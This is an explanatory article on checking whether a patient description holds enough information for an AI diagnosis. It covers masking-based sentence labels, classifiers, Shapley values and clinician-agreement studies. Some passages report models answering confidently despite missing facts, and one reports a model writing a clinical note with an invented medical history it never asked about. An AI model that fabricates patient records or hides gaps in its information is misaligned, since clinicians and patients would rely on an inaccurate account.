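# Judging whether a patient description holds enough information for a safe AI diagnosis

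## What makes a patient description sufficient for a diagnosis?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can propose a diagnosis from a written description of a patient's complaint, history, examination and any test results. The diagnosis can be wrong because the model lacks medical knowledge or combines the facts badly, or because the description omits a fact that would have changed the answer. A better model may not help much when such a fact is missing. Some researchers have therefore added a check before the diagnosis that estimates whether the description holds enough information and determines what should happen if it does not.

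A patient description is sufficient when the stated facts support the diagnosis well enough for someone to act on it. Sufficiency is hard to measure directly. Word count, the number of completed form fields and the model's own confidence are easier to measure, which makes them tempting substitutes, but any of them can be high when sufficiency is low.

### From text to diagnosis

A language model is trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next, then adjusted towards answers that people prefer. When someone gives it a patient description and an instruction such as "give the most likely diagnosis", it generates the diagnosis piece by piece. Jia, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *ICA-RAG*, write this as D = LLM(Q, prompt), where Q is the patient information, prompt is the instruction and D is the diagnosis. If a fact about the patient is missing from Q,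 the model can only guess it.

A doctor with the same text would rarely settle on one disease immediately. Doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, and then use questions, examination and tests to rank these candidates or rule them out. Models can write such lists too. The list for chest pain is long. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,302 real emergency encounters from a Boston hospital in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, and it took 94 different main diagnoses to cover half of them. The causes ranged from muscle pain and acid reflux to heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and aortic dissection.

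### An invented patient

Aortic dissection is a tear in the inner lining of the body's main artery, through which blood forces its way between the layers of the wall. It is the true diagnosis of the following patient, who is fictional:

1. A 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours.
2. The pain is tearing and runs to between the shoulder blades.
3. He has had high blood pressure for 15 years.
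4. He had his appendix removed at 20.
5. His appetite and sleep are normal.
6. His blood pressure is 178/96 in the right arm and 132/80 in the left.
7. His abdomen is soft.
8. The ECG shows no ST elevation.
9. He has no allergies.
10. He lives with his wife.

Sentences 2, 3 and 6 point to an aortic dissection. *Surgical Management of Acute Type A Aortic Dissection* (Kiridly, Catalano and colleagues, 2026), a review of dissections near the heart, describes abrupt, severe pain in the chest or upper back, often tearing, and blood pressure that differs between the arms. It names high blood pressure as the most significant modifiable risk factor. The upper readings in sentence 6 differ by 46 mmHg, and a case report, *Unmasking a Silent Threat*, counts any difference above 20 mmHg as a high-risk feature.

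The invented man is an easy case, chosen to make the role of each sentence plain. Real patients' symptoms are often less clear. More than 90% of dissections near the heart begin with sudden chest pain, according to the review *Type A Aortic Dissection*, but the symptoms vary and fit other emergencies as well. The case report *Acute Coronary Syndrome and Acute Abdomen Suspected for Type B Aortic Dissection* states that the classic findings are often absent.

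Sentence 8 is a pertinent negative, a finding reported as absent or normal that helps rule out a disease. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and ST elevation on it marks one major kind of heart attack. Its absence makes that kind of heart attack less likely but does very little to rule out dissection. The patient in *Stanford Type A Aortic Dissection During Adjuvant Capecitabine Chemotherapy for Colorectal Cancer* had an ECG without ST changes, and a scan then showed a tear running from the ascending aorta into the abdomen.

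Sentence 9 is also a negative, but no disease on the list becomes less likely because of it. (It may matter an hour later, when someone wants to inject dye for a scan.)

Reporting a negative finding also differs from not mentioning it. The ten sentences don't mention a heart murmur, so a reader cannot tell whether a doctor listened and heard none or nobody listened. When a patient's troponin (a protein that injured heart muscle releases) was too low to detect, Wu and colleagues recorded a negative result instead of treating the value as missing.

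Models also gave too much weight to negative results in a test where they had to order examinations one at a time. Some missed aortic dissections because they didn't order the scan that shows the aorta after a coronary cause seemed to be ruled out.

### What retrieval adds, and what it cannot add

Many medical systems supplement the model's training with retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds the most relevant passages in a library of medical documents and supplies them alongside the description. The formula then gains a term, d, for the retrieved text: D = LLM(Q, d, prompt). For the invented man, a passage on dissection might explain that unequal arm pressures are a warning sign, which could help a model that had given sentence 6 too little weight. Jia and colleagues caution that poor passages can also introduce errors.

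If sentence 6 is deleted, retrieval may still find the same passage, with the same explanation, but it can't supply this man's left-arm blood pressure. Someone has to measure it. For this reason, *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) treats information missing from the input and gaps in the model's knowledge as separate problems. Retrieval fills gaps in the model's knowledge, but when patient information is missing, it can at most indicate which fact someone should find.

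### Enough for which decision?

Sentence 1 describes a 58-year-old man who has had chest pain for two hours. Dozens of diseases could cause that pain, so the sentence alone is far too little for a diagnosis, but it is enough to send him to an emergency department because some of those diseases can kill within hours and nobody can rule them out at his home.

With sentences 2, 3 and 6 added, dissection becomes a strong suspicion. Kiridly and colleagues advise a prompt CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries, whenever suspicion is high. A model that had to name the most likely disease could be scored as fully correct at this point, but a surgeon would ordinarily still want the scan. A dissection that involves the ascending aorta, the stretch nearest the heart, calls for emergency surgery, while doctors usually treat one confined to the descending aorta with drugs. Nothing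 in the ten sentences shows which kind this man has, so the description is sufficient for ordering the scan but not for choosing the treatment.

A description can hold enough information for one answer to a question but not for another. Sentence 1 supports "go to hospital" but falls far short of supporting "stay at home". Reassurance needs more evidence than escalation because one missed catastrophe does more harm than many false alarms. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, put this imbalance at the centre of triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They accept that false alarms also do harm, since a system that refers everybody fills emergency departments and sets off needless tests.

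Waiting for a fuller description can also harm the patient. Kiridly and colleagues report that, without surgery, mortality from a dissection near the heart rises by roughly 1–2% per hour during the first day. But an AI can act while it is still asking questions. In one simulated consultation in *ResidencyRL* (2026), a patient reported having trouble speaking twice that morning. Over about ten turns, the trained model asked about medicines, heart rhythm, family history and other topics, and repeatedly told the patient that the matter was urgent.

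Naming the disease and choosing where the patient should go are separate decisions that take separate skills. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested three models, all old by now, on ten complete medical scenarios and scored the two tasks separately. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases but chose the right level of care in only 56.3%.

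### Length, full forms and confidence

Length is the crudest measure of sufficiency. Removing sentences 4, 5, 9 and 10 from the example would hardly affect the diagnosis, and twenty more sentences about the man's job and holidays would not help. Counting only the medically relevant facts is better, but Watanabe and colleagues point out that a few such facts can be enough, while many can still be insufficient. Sometimes the known facts settle a decision whatever the missing ones turn out to be. In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) call such a decision determinable.

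*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* sorted practising doctors' chat logs from two randomised trials by how much of each case the doctor had entered: all of it, selected pieces, a summary, or only short queries. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. This is weak evidence about models, because the doctors had the case in front of them and could make up for anything they hadn't told the chatbot.

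A patient description can fill in every section of a form and still lack the information needed for a safe diagnosis. *ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for testing models' clinical reasoning, has a rubric item for the completeness of the medical history, which awards 2 points for each section covered, up to 10. The item lists six sections, so a record can omit one of them, even the history of the present illness, and still earn full marks. This does little harm in ClinDEF, which scores the evidence behind the diagnosis separately, but the item would be a poor safety check on its own. If sentence 6 were replaced with "blood pressure is 178/96", the blood pressure field would still be filled in, but the description would lose its most telling sign.

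A model can also fill in fields with information it made up. In the *ResidencyRL* consultation about lost speech, the version of the model from before the extra training wrote a clinical note with a complete medical and medication history. It had asked the patient about none of it, and the physician reviewer flagged the entries as invented.

The remaining question is whether a model becomes less confident when it has less information. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, simulated 1,000 headache consultations and varied how many of 40 clinical features came up in each. They then asked two models whether the patient needed a brain scan or a lumbar puncture (a needle test of the spinal fluid), and let them answer that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 gave that answer 5.2% of the time with all 40 features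 and 13.8% of the time with only eight. Its list of possible diagnoses did not grow, averaging 5.28 diseases with all 40 features and 5.27 with eight.

Those rates do not show how often the model should have withheld a diagnosis, since eight features are sometimes enough. The need to withhold an answer is clearer in cases of suspected bleeding around the brain, where the need for a lumbar puncture can depend on whether twelve hours have passed since the headache began. When the transcript lacked the time of onset, both models still tended to answer yes or no. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports similar failures in newer models. After the experimenters withheld the second half of the user's last message, one model gave a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without mentioning that anything might be missing.

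Sivanathan and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards a model for continuing the text it is given but not for detecting missing information. The explanation is plausible, but one cannot predict every model's behavior from how models learn.

A sufficient description does not guarantee a correct answer, although Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) found in *MedClarify* that accuracy falls when parts of a case are missing. Wu and colleagues took the encounters that models had got wrong while ordering their own tests and gave the same models the whole record at once. The models failed again in 45% of those encounters. A check on the description can catch only the errors that come from missing facts.

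### Partial accounts are the normal case

Much of the evidence that models diagnose well comes from material with no missing information. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) notes that licensing-exam questions contain everything needed to answer them. Clinicians at work do not have all the information at the start, and patients have even less. Auger and Scott cite an estimate that 230 million people a week consult language models about health.

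Bean and colleagues studied how members of the public describe a medical case to a model. They gave 1,298 people in Britain a scenario to act out, most of them with a model to consult, and later examined 30 of the conversations. In 16 of the 30, the first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. Missing information explains only part of this gap, because the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the conversations and many users then left it out of their final answer.

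People may also write less when they expect a machine to read their description. In a study described in the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), 500 participants wrote simulated reports of headache or flu-like symptoms. Those who believed a chatbot would read the report wrote 228.7 characters on average, compared with 255.6 for those who expected a doctor. The chatbot reports were also less suitable for judging urgency, which is more important than the difference in length, since that difference proves little by itself for the reasons already given.

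Clinicians also send descriptions with little detail. On *MedArena* (2026), a platform where clinicians compare models on their own questions, about a fifth of the queries concern cases and diagnoses, and these are often very short. One describes an otherwise healthy 50-year-old with a first seizure and gives very little other information.

### Proceed, get more, or warn

Suppose a system receives only sentences 1, 9 and 10 of the example: the patient has had chest pain for two hours, has no allergies and lives with his wife. The system has three options. It can diagnose from what it has, which is reasonable if the description is sufficient for the decision at hand and reckless if the next step is to reassure the man. It can get more information by retrieving medical text or asking about the patient, though here only asking would reveal the tearing pain and the unequal arm pressures. Or it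 can warn whoever will use the answer that the description is sparse and the diagnosis may be wrong, ideally along with advice to go to hospital now, which sentence 1 already justifies. ICA-RAG, the system built by Jia and colleagues, uses a score to choose among the three, but it gets more information only by retrieving medical text, never by asking the patient.

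## How is each sentence labelled by its importance to the diagnosis?

ICA-RAG computes its score from labels on individual sentences. A sentence is labelled A if it is critical to the diagnosis, B if it is useful and C if it is unimportant. Having doctors assign these labels is slow and expensive, so Jia and colleagues, who released the system in February 2025 under the name FIND, automated the work. They took patients whose diagnosis was already known, had a language model diagnose them repeatedly, each time with one sentence missing, and recorded when the diagnosis was wrong.

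### Diagnosing with and without each sentence

The procedure starts from a finished medical record, with the doctor's diagnosis as the correct answer. A program splits the patient information into sentences. The model first diagnoses from the whole text, then diagnoses again for each sentence in order, with only that sentence removed. Removing a sentence is called masking. A record of n sentences requires n + 1 diagnoses, so the ten-sentence description of the invented man with the aortic dissection would require eleven.

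Suppose the model answers "aortic dissection" from all ten sentences. If it gives the same answer without sentence 4, the appendix operation, sentence 4 is a C. If it switches to "heart attack" without sentence 6, the unequal arm pressures, sentence 6 is an A. D is again the model's diagnosis from the full text, D′ is its diagnosis from the masked text, and R is the doctor's diagnosis. A sentence is an A when D ≈ R but D′ does not match R.

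The prompt lets the model list several diseases, and the doctor's diagnosis may contain several too. Jia and colleagues don't explain how much of a list must match for ≈ to hold and a masked run to count as correct. To score finished diagnoses, they match disease names loosely to ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. If the model keeps "aortic dissection" but drops "hypertension", the masked sentence could be labelled A or C.

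The labels also concern only the name of the disease, so an allergy to scan dye would normally be a C.

### When the full record already gives the wrong answer

If the model misdiagnoses the full record, masking a sentence can't turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, so Jia and colleagues instead use the sentence to search a library of documents on 5,200 diseases. A standard formula, BM25, ranks the documents by the words they share with the sentence, giving rare words more weight. The sentence is labelled B if the search returns a document on the true disease, and C otherwise.

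Matching words is a rough test of usefulness. One diagram in the paper pairs a sentence about normal muscle tone and reflexes in all four limbs with a document on myotonic dystrophy, a muscle disease, that describes reduced tone and weakened reflexes in all four limbs. The two share many words but describe opposite findings. If a patient with that disease had normal tone and reflexes, the sentence could be labelled B even though it is evidence against the correct diagnosis.

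In their basic form, the rules give only A or C to sentences from a correctly diagnosed record. That is too harsh on repeated facts. A symptom often appears both in the chief complaint and in the history of the present illness, so the model can still read it in one place after the other is gone. Jia and colleagues therefore added a correction: they run the search on every C sentence in these records too, and raise the sentence to B if it finds the true disease. The full set of rules is then:

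| Diagnosis from the full record | Diagnosis without the sentence | Search finds the true disease | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Not needed | A |
| Right | Right | Yes | B |
| Right | Right | No | C |
| Wrong | Not needed | Yes | B |
| Wrong | Not needed | No | C |

After the correction, the search separates B from C in every record, and masking decides only whether a sentence is an A.

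### The labels also describe the labelling model

A sentence can be labelled A only if the model diagnosed the full record correctly, so a misdiagnosed record has no A sentences, even if some plainly point to the disease. The paper's default model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the paper names no other for the labelling. Prompted to diagnose without retrieval, this model has an F1 score of about 49% on the collection that supplied the training records. F1 accounts for both missed diseases and wrongly added ones, so it isn't the share of records diagnosed correctly, but a score this low means that many of the diagnoses were wrong or incomplete.

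Misdiagnosed records often contain the decisive fact. *CDEG* (Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026) audited 117 wrong diagnoses by an AI agent that had to collect its own evidence about hospital patients. The agent did not obtain the decisive evidence in 59 cases, had it but failed to use it properly in 44, and had conflicting evidence in 14. Under ICA-RAG's rules, the decisive sentences in those 44 cases could be labelled B at best.

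A better labelling model would change the labels in two opposite ways. It would diagnose more records correctly, so more records could contain an A. It would also need any given sentence less often, so some existing As would become Bs or Cs. The labels would change even though the patients were the same, so an A means that one particular model needed that sentence in that record, which is a narrower claim than "critical to the diagnosis".

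Some sentences may be labelled A by chance. Jia and colleagues turn off random sampling, so the model gives the same answer each time it is given the same text. But if the model rates dissection and heart attack as about equally likely, almost any change to the text could change its answer. The sentence about appetite and sleep could then be labelled A because of a single run.

### Training a classifier to predict the labels

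Both the masking rule and the search rule need the true diagnosis, which is unknown for a new patient. The labelled records are therefore used to train a classifier, a second and much smaller model that predicts a sentence's label from its wording.

Jia and colleagues trained the classifier on 516 records, about 5% of a collection of 10,450 from a Chinese medical website, sampled proportionally across medical departments. They kept these records out of the later tests of the whole system. The classifier is a Chinese version of BERT, a type of language model from 2018, with 110 million parameters. It processes one sentence at a time because small models tend to rely on superficial features when judging a long medical text as a whole.

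The classifier gives the same label as the annotation procedure for 86.28% of sentences. Two alternatives, StructBERT and T5, reached 85.28% and 84.34%. The paper doesn't describe how test sentences were separated from training sentences, so these figures may overstate how well all three perform. They also measure agreement with the automatic labels, so a classifier gets credit for reproducing a wrong label.

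The errors are more informative than the total. For BERT they fall as follows:

| Label from the procedure | Classifier says A | Classifier says B | Classifier says C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| B | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 2% | 98% |

The bottom row shows that the classifier almost never mistakes sentences about normal sleep or a quiet home life for critical ones, so padding a description with them will rarely create false As. The classifier also rarely labels an A sentence as C, which matters because ICA-RAG leaves C sentences out of its searches for medical literature.

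The classifier is weakest on the middle row, the useful sentences (B). It labels nearly a third of them critical (A), which inflates the completeness score because an A counts for more than a B. It also labels 12% of true As as B or C, but this offsets the inflation only partly. At these rates, the classifier will report too many As whenever a record has more than about four Bs for every ten As. Too high a score is the worse error for a safety check, because a high score lets the system diagnose directly.

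T5 does even worse on true Bs: it labels 46% of them critical and only 39% useful. Yet its overall accuracy is only two points below BERT's. Both results can hold for the same test sentences only if almost none of them were Cs, so the accuracies and the error tables probably come from different samples.

### Importance that a single sentence cannot show

Jia and colleagues illustrate the confusion between A and B with two findings, obvious purpura on both legs (purple spots from bleeding under the skin) and multiple thyroid nodules. Both are abnormal, and the classifier has trouble identifying which is decisive. More training would fix only part of this, because the same sentence can belong in A in one record and C in another, and the classifier isn't given the rest of the record. In a patient with inflamed small blood vessels, for example, the purpura may settle the diagnosis while the nodules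 are incidental, and the reverse may be true in a patient with thyroid disease.

Some facts matter only in combination. Suppose a nurse had typed the invented man's sentence 6 as two sentences, "Blood pressure is 178/96 in the right arm" and "Blood pressure is 132/80 in the left arm". Masking might still label both sentences A, because removing either reading makes the comparison impossible. But the classifier has to label "132/80 in the left arm" by itself, and would probably choose C because the reading is unremarkable.

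A classifier could also take the other sentences as input. In *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deng similarly uses a small model to predict how much each retrieved passage will influence the answer, based on the passage's relevance to the question and its interactions with the other passages. Using this design for patient records would bring back the long inputs that Jia and colleagues avoided by splitting the records into sentences, though perhaps that is worthwhile.

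### Facts that can replace each other

A deeper problem with masking is that it can underrate repeated facts. If two sentences carry the same decisive fact, the model can still answer correctly when only one is masked, so neither is labelled A. Jia and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that the labels need manual inspection and revision, but they don't report how many they revised. Their search correction can raise such sentences from C to B, but never to A.

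Two different facts can have the same effect as a repeated one. A competent model might diagnose the invented man's dissection from his high blood pressure and either the tearing pain (sentence 2) or the unequal arm pressures (sentence 6). Masking either sentence would then leave the other, so the two most telling sentences in the description would both be labelled B. If the doctor had forgotten to measure the left arm, sentence 2 would probably have been labelled A.

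Pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, is a precise example of the paradox. *Learning What Matters* (Li, Shung and Stadie) summarises the diagnostic rule: a patient needs at least two of three findings, which are abdominal pain, a raised pancreatic enzyme and typical signs on a scan. If a model follows this rule and the record contains exactly two of the findings, masking either one breaks the diagnosis, so both sentences are labelled A. If the record contains all three, masking any one leaves the diagnosis intact, so no sentence is labelled A, even though the case for pancreatitis is stronger. This is the wrong way round for labels that are meant to feed into a measure of completeness.

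The training records probably made this worse. The collection's compilers had screened out records that lacked critical information, and the fuller a record is, the more likely another sentence can replace the masked one.

In use, the classifier lessens the paradox because it labels each sentence separately, so a third finding can't change the labels of the first two. But it also introduces an error when the chief complaint and the history both mention tearing chest pain in the same words, because it gives both sentences the same label and the fact counts twice.

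### Averaging over many subsets

Masking compares the full text with the same text minus one sentence. A sentence's effect could be very different in a shorter text. One way to account for this is to average the sentence's effect over many possible texts. The best-known average of this kind is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

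To apply it here, put the sentences in a random order and add them one by one to an empty page. Let v(S) be 1 if the model gives the right diagnosis from the set of sentences S, and 0 if it doesn't. When sentence i arrives, its contribution is

v(S with i added) − v(S),

where S is the set of sentences already on the page. The Shapley value of sentence i is its average contribution over all possible orders.

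A record might have only two sentences, X and Y, which state the same decisive fact. The model is then right if it sees either or both, and wrong if it sees neither. Masking only X leaves v at 1, so X scores 0, and the same goes for Y. The Shapley value instead averages each sentence's contribution over both orders in which the sentences can be added. The first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages ½, and together they account for the whole gain from an empty page to a correct diagnosis.

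Now let X and Y be the readings from the two arms, and suppose that the model needs both. Whichever arrives second contributes 1, so each again averages ½. The Shapley value gives redundant facts their due but can't tell them apart from facts that are useless alone. Masking does tell them apart:

| Method | X or Y is enough | X and Y are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one sentence from the full text | 0 each | 1 each |
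| Add one sentence to an empty text | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

The difference matters for safety because the diagnosis can still be made without one of two copies, but not without one of the arm readings. A system would need the first and third rows together to determine both how much a fact contributes and whether the rest of the record is enough without it.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is often impractical, because ten sentences have 1,024 possible subsets and thirty have more than a billion. Programs therefore estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which sentences can be added. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, also uses random sampling. It removes random selections of sentences from the text, records how probable the model's original answer remains each time, and fits a linear formula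 that gives each sentence a weight. Two copies of a fact would both get a positive weight, because some random selections remove both.

ContextCite explains whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. Unlike ICA-RAG's labelling procedure, it doesn't need the true diagnosis, so it could run on a new patient. But its weights show which sentences the model relied on, and these may not be the ones that matter to the true diagnosis. If a model wrongly diagnosed a heart attack in the invented man, the sentences that led to that error would get the highest weights. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

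The middle row of the table resembles the approach of Dai and colleagues, who run an agent four times on the same patient and pair each failed run with a similar successful one. They extract individual facts from both runs in a standard vocabulary that records details such as whether a finding was present and where in the body it was. They then add a fact found only in the successful run to the evidence from the failed run, and ask a second model, GPT-5.5, to choose between the two diagnoses. They keep the fact as decision-critical if it changes the choice from the wrong diagnosis to the right one, whichever diagnosis comes first in the prompt.

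A fact that the failed run lacked passes this test even if the successful run found it in two places. If two missing facts are decisive only together, both fail, because the procedure adds one at a time. Another test covers evidence that the agent saw but ignored. It draws the second model's attention to a fact that was in both runs and checks whether the choice changes. The procedure can thus find critical facts in cases that the agent sometimes gets wrong, which ICA-RAG's masking rule can't do, but the agent must diagnose the patient correctly at least once in four attempts.

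Dai and colleagues compiled the facts that passed their tests into a guide for diagnosing later patients. On 200 test cases, an agent was right 53.0% of the time with the guide and 41.5% without it. When the guide included every candidate fact, untested, accuracy was only 43.5%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the testing, which is a good reason to check importance by experiment. However, the result measures how well the collected facts guide an agent. No one compared the facts one by one with an independent standard, so individual labels could still be wrong.

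### Scoring facts in place of sentences

Sentence boundaries are also arbitrary. One doctor may write "tearing pain, long-standing high blood pressure, unequal arm pressures, no allergies" as a single sentence, while another may use four sentences for the same content. Masking would give the first version one label and the second four. Several systems avoid this by splitting the text into atomic facts, each stating a single finding.

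*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, designed to check summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. A model extracts the facts from the conversation, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, and rates each fact as critical, important or other. The penalty for leaving a fact out of the summary is 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. ICA-RAG later used the same three numbers as the weights for A, B and C.

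Schumacher and colleagues also accounted for redundancy by having the model group facts that support or refute a diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism. Pain and swelling at the same joint, for instance, both suggest inflammation. Each fact in a group of size |S| gets a uniqueness score of 1/|S|, so pain and swelling get ½ each, and a fact with no substitute gets 1. This is the Shapley value each fact would have if any one of them were enough. The final weight is the higher of the importance rating and the uniqueness score. A fact that looks minor can therefore get full weight if it is the only support for an unlikely disease, as when eating iceberg lettuce is the only hint of a Listeria infection.

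No diagnosis is rerun to check these ratings, and some of them are doubtful. The paper's sample patient has congestive heart failure and complains of fatigue and dizziness. A description that leaves out her low haemoglobin loses the full 1 point, which seems right. One that leaves out that she isn't short of breath and can lie flat at night loses 0.1, the same as for leaving out the two cheeseburgers she ate while travelling. But breathlessness and trouble lying flat are classic signs of worsening heart failure, so their absence is a pertinent negative.

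SIFT, a more recent system by Li and colleagues, gives GPT-5.1 the true diagnosis and has it score each fact from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a hallmark of the disease). Li and colleagues use the scores to train agents to order informative tests. Their records of real emergency patients contain 131 facts on average, and 88% of these facts score 0.

No sentence is removed during scoring, so a sentence doesn't score lower because others carry the same information. In one example, a 76-year-old man has Bouveret syndrome, in which a gallstone passes through an abnormal channel into the gut and blocks the way out of the stomach. The channel, the mass on the scan and the stone seen through the endoscope all score 3. With masking, each might have seemed dispensable because the other two would remain in the description.

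However, knowing the answer creates its own bias. The same man's lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, was 394 (the upper limit of normal is 63). By the two-of-three rule, that reading and his abdominal pain would make any doctor think of pancreatitis. The lipase reading scores 0 because it doesn't help confirm Bouveret syndrome. In the emergency records, normal findings also score 0 by default, unless they confirm the exact form of the disease. Such scores measure how well a fact supports the right answer in hindsight, but someone who doesn't yet know the answer also needs the facts that raise or exclude the alternatives. The invented man's ECG without ST elevation is such a fact, and it would probably score 0 too.

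For the published case reports, the extraction step also leaves out whatever the patient reported, and the agent receives the opening complaint separately. This suits a system that chooses tests, but a completeness check built the same way would never score a symptom such as the tearing pain.

Li and colleagues offer evidence that the importance of the collected facts predicts a correct diagnosis better than their quantity. Four versions of an agent collected evidence on 81 test cases, mostly of rare diseases, and GPT-5.1 made every diagnosis from that evidence. The share of hallmark findings among the collected facts predicted a correct diagnosis (p < 0.001). The share of all available facts that an agent had collected was a weaker predictor and was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). This result is not very surprising, since a hallmark finding comes close to naming the disease and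 GPT-5.1 had also assigned the importance scores.

Pancreatitis, where no single finding decides the diagnosis, was also a problem here. After training on these scores, Qwen3-32B diagnosed gallbladder inflammation better than any other model in the comparison (74% correct) and pancreatitis worse than any other (35%). Li and colleagues suggest that the training works poorly when the diagnostic value is spread over several findings. But the scores can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi-K2.5 had the same kind of training and reached 63% on pancreatitis, close to the best result. The test included only 26 pancreatitis patients, so chance may have widened the gap.

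## Do clinicians and models agree on which sentences matter?

The labels described so far came from models or from small classifiers trained to copy them. To check the models, clinicians can label the same kind of text by hand. In the comparison closest to diagnosis, models and clinicians agreed on roughly half to two thirds of the important sentences. But clinicians also disagree with each other, and "important" can mean different things.

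### How the trainees made their labels

In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees, mostly senior medical students, to answer multiple-choice questions about written patient cases. The questions came from four collections: MMLU (exam questions), MedBullets (practice for the US licensing exam), the JAMA Clinical Challenge (difficult published cases) and MedXpertQA (even harder questions, with ten answer options). Trainees first chose an answer, then labelled every sentence of the case as high relevance, low relevance or irrelevant.

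These labels resemble A, B and C. A sentence has high relevance if the answer would change significantly without it, so the trainees were in effect masking sentences mentally. Low relevance covers background, and also findings that help rule out other diseases, so the invented man's ECG without ST elevation would have low relevance.

Hao and colleagues kept a trainee's labels only if the trainee had answered correctly, which left 2,918 of 6,224 sets of labels. The rule makes sense because someone who misread a case is unlikely to judge well which sentences matter, but it also removes many hard cases. The final collection included 318 of the 750 sampled MedXpertQA questions, compared with 193 of 250 from MMLU. The rule also keeps labels from trainees who guessed correctly, and with four options a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The 2,918 sets covered 1,404 questions, or about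 two sets each. In 104 of these questions every sentence was highly relevant, so there was nothing to remove, leaving 1,300 usable questions.

The researchers averaged the trainees' labels, counting high as 1, low as 0.5 and irrelevant as 0. If one trainee chose "high" and another "irrelevant", the result was "low", so the final labels hide some sharp disagreements. In a survey afterwards, 58.6% of the trainees who replied called the task moderately ambiguous.

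### How often the models agreed

The models in the comparison are all old by now:

| Model | Agreement with trainees | Source of the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 65.9% | ContextCite |
| Qwen-14B | 56.2% | ContextCite |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | The model's own labels |
| Qwen-72B | 44.9% | ContextCite |

The ContextCite labels reflect how much each sentence affected the model's answer. GPT-4o instead labeled the sentences three times using the trainees' instructions, and the majority label was used. Its figure is therefore based on its own labels, which may not match what it relied on to answer, so its place in the ranking is not very informative.

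The percentages also include agreement by chance. If half the sentences in a case are highly relevant, a program that picks half the sentences at random will find about half of the relevant ones. Models with higher accuracy did not agree more with the trainees. On MMLU, Qwen-72B had 89.3% accuracy but only 26.9% agreement, while Llama-70B had 77.9% accuracy and 70.7% agreement.

In one example, a 29-year-old woman has low back pain. She has started a job that involves walking several miles a day, the pain doesn't spread, she has had no injury, and she takes only the contraceptive pill. The correct answer is "right-on-right sacral torsion", a twist of the bone at the base of the spine. The trainees gave a high label only to the sentence with her age and back pain. GPT-4o also gave a high label to the sentence about the pain not spreading, and Llama-70B gave high scores to both of these and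 to the sentence about walking. Hao and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to surface patterns.

That may be right, but the four printed sentences don't show whether the torsion is on the right or the left, and both were among the options. The trainees and the models were therefore ranking sentences in a description that doesn't support its diagnosis. Comparing their labels can't show whether a description is sufficient, because even an insufficient one can have a most important sentence.

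### Removing what the trainees thought unimportant

Hao and colleagues also tested whether models depend on sentences that the trainees considered dispensable. They had each model answer from the full case, then from the highly relevant sentences alone. Their Spurious Rate is

(questions right with the full case but wrong with the shortened one) ÷ (questions right with the full case).

If a model answers 80 questions correctly and then gets 8 of those wrong after the cut, the rate is 10%. Published rates range from 1.6% for Llama-70B on MMLU to 18.5% for Qwen-14B on MedBullets. GPT-4o's rates are between 2.1% and 6.5%.

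The formula divides by the number of questions a model got right before the cut, but the published rates seem to be calculated over all questions. On MMLU, the four models' rates correspond to 3, 4, 5 and 19 of all 193 questions. If so, the true rates are higher, especially on MedXpertQA, where the models got most questions wrong. Qwen-14B's 8.8% on MedXpertQA would mean that it lost 28 correct answers out of 318 questions. It got 67 right after the cut, so it would have had at most 95 right before and lost at least 29% of them.

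Calling these answers "spurious" assumes that the trainees judged the removed sentences correctly. Some of those sentences were pertinent negatives, which the instructions classed as low relevance. A model that relies on one to rule out another disease is reasoning well. A model that is close to guessing may also change its answer after any edit.

Accuracy mostly rose after the cut:

| Correct answers, before → after (%) | MMLU | JAMA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
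|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 84.2 → 89.3 | 55.2 → 64.5 | 65.8 → 76.4 | 23.5 → 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 → 96.4 | 68.5 → 78.7 | 74.5 → 84.1 | 16.4 → 41.2 |
| Qwen-72B | 89.3 → 92.2 | 57.9 → 67.9 | 62.4 → 67.6 | 16.2 → 27.0 |
| Llama-70B | 77.9 → 92.2 | 48.1 → 66.8 | 48.7 → 69.6 | 14.9 → 21.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 69.8 → 66.3 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 40.9 → 44.2 | 18.9 → 21.1 |

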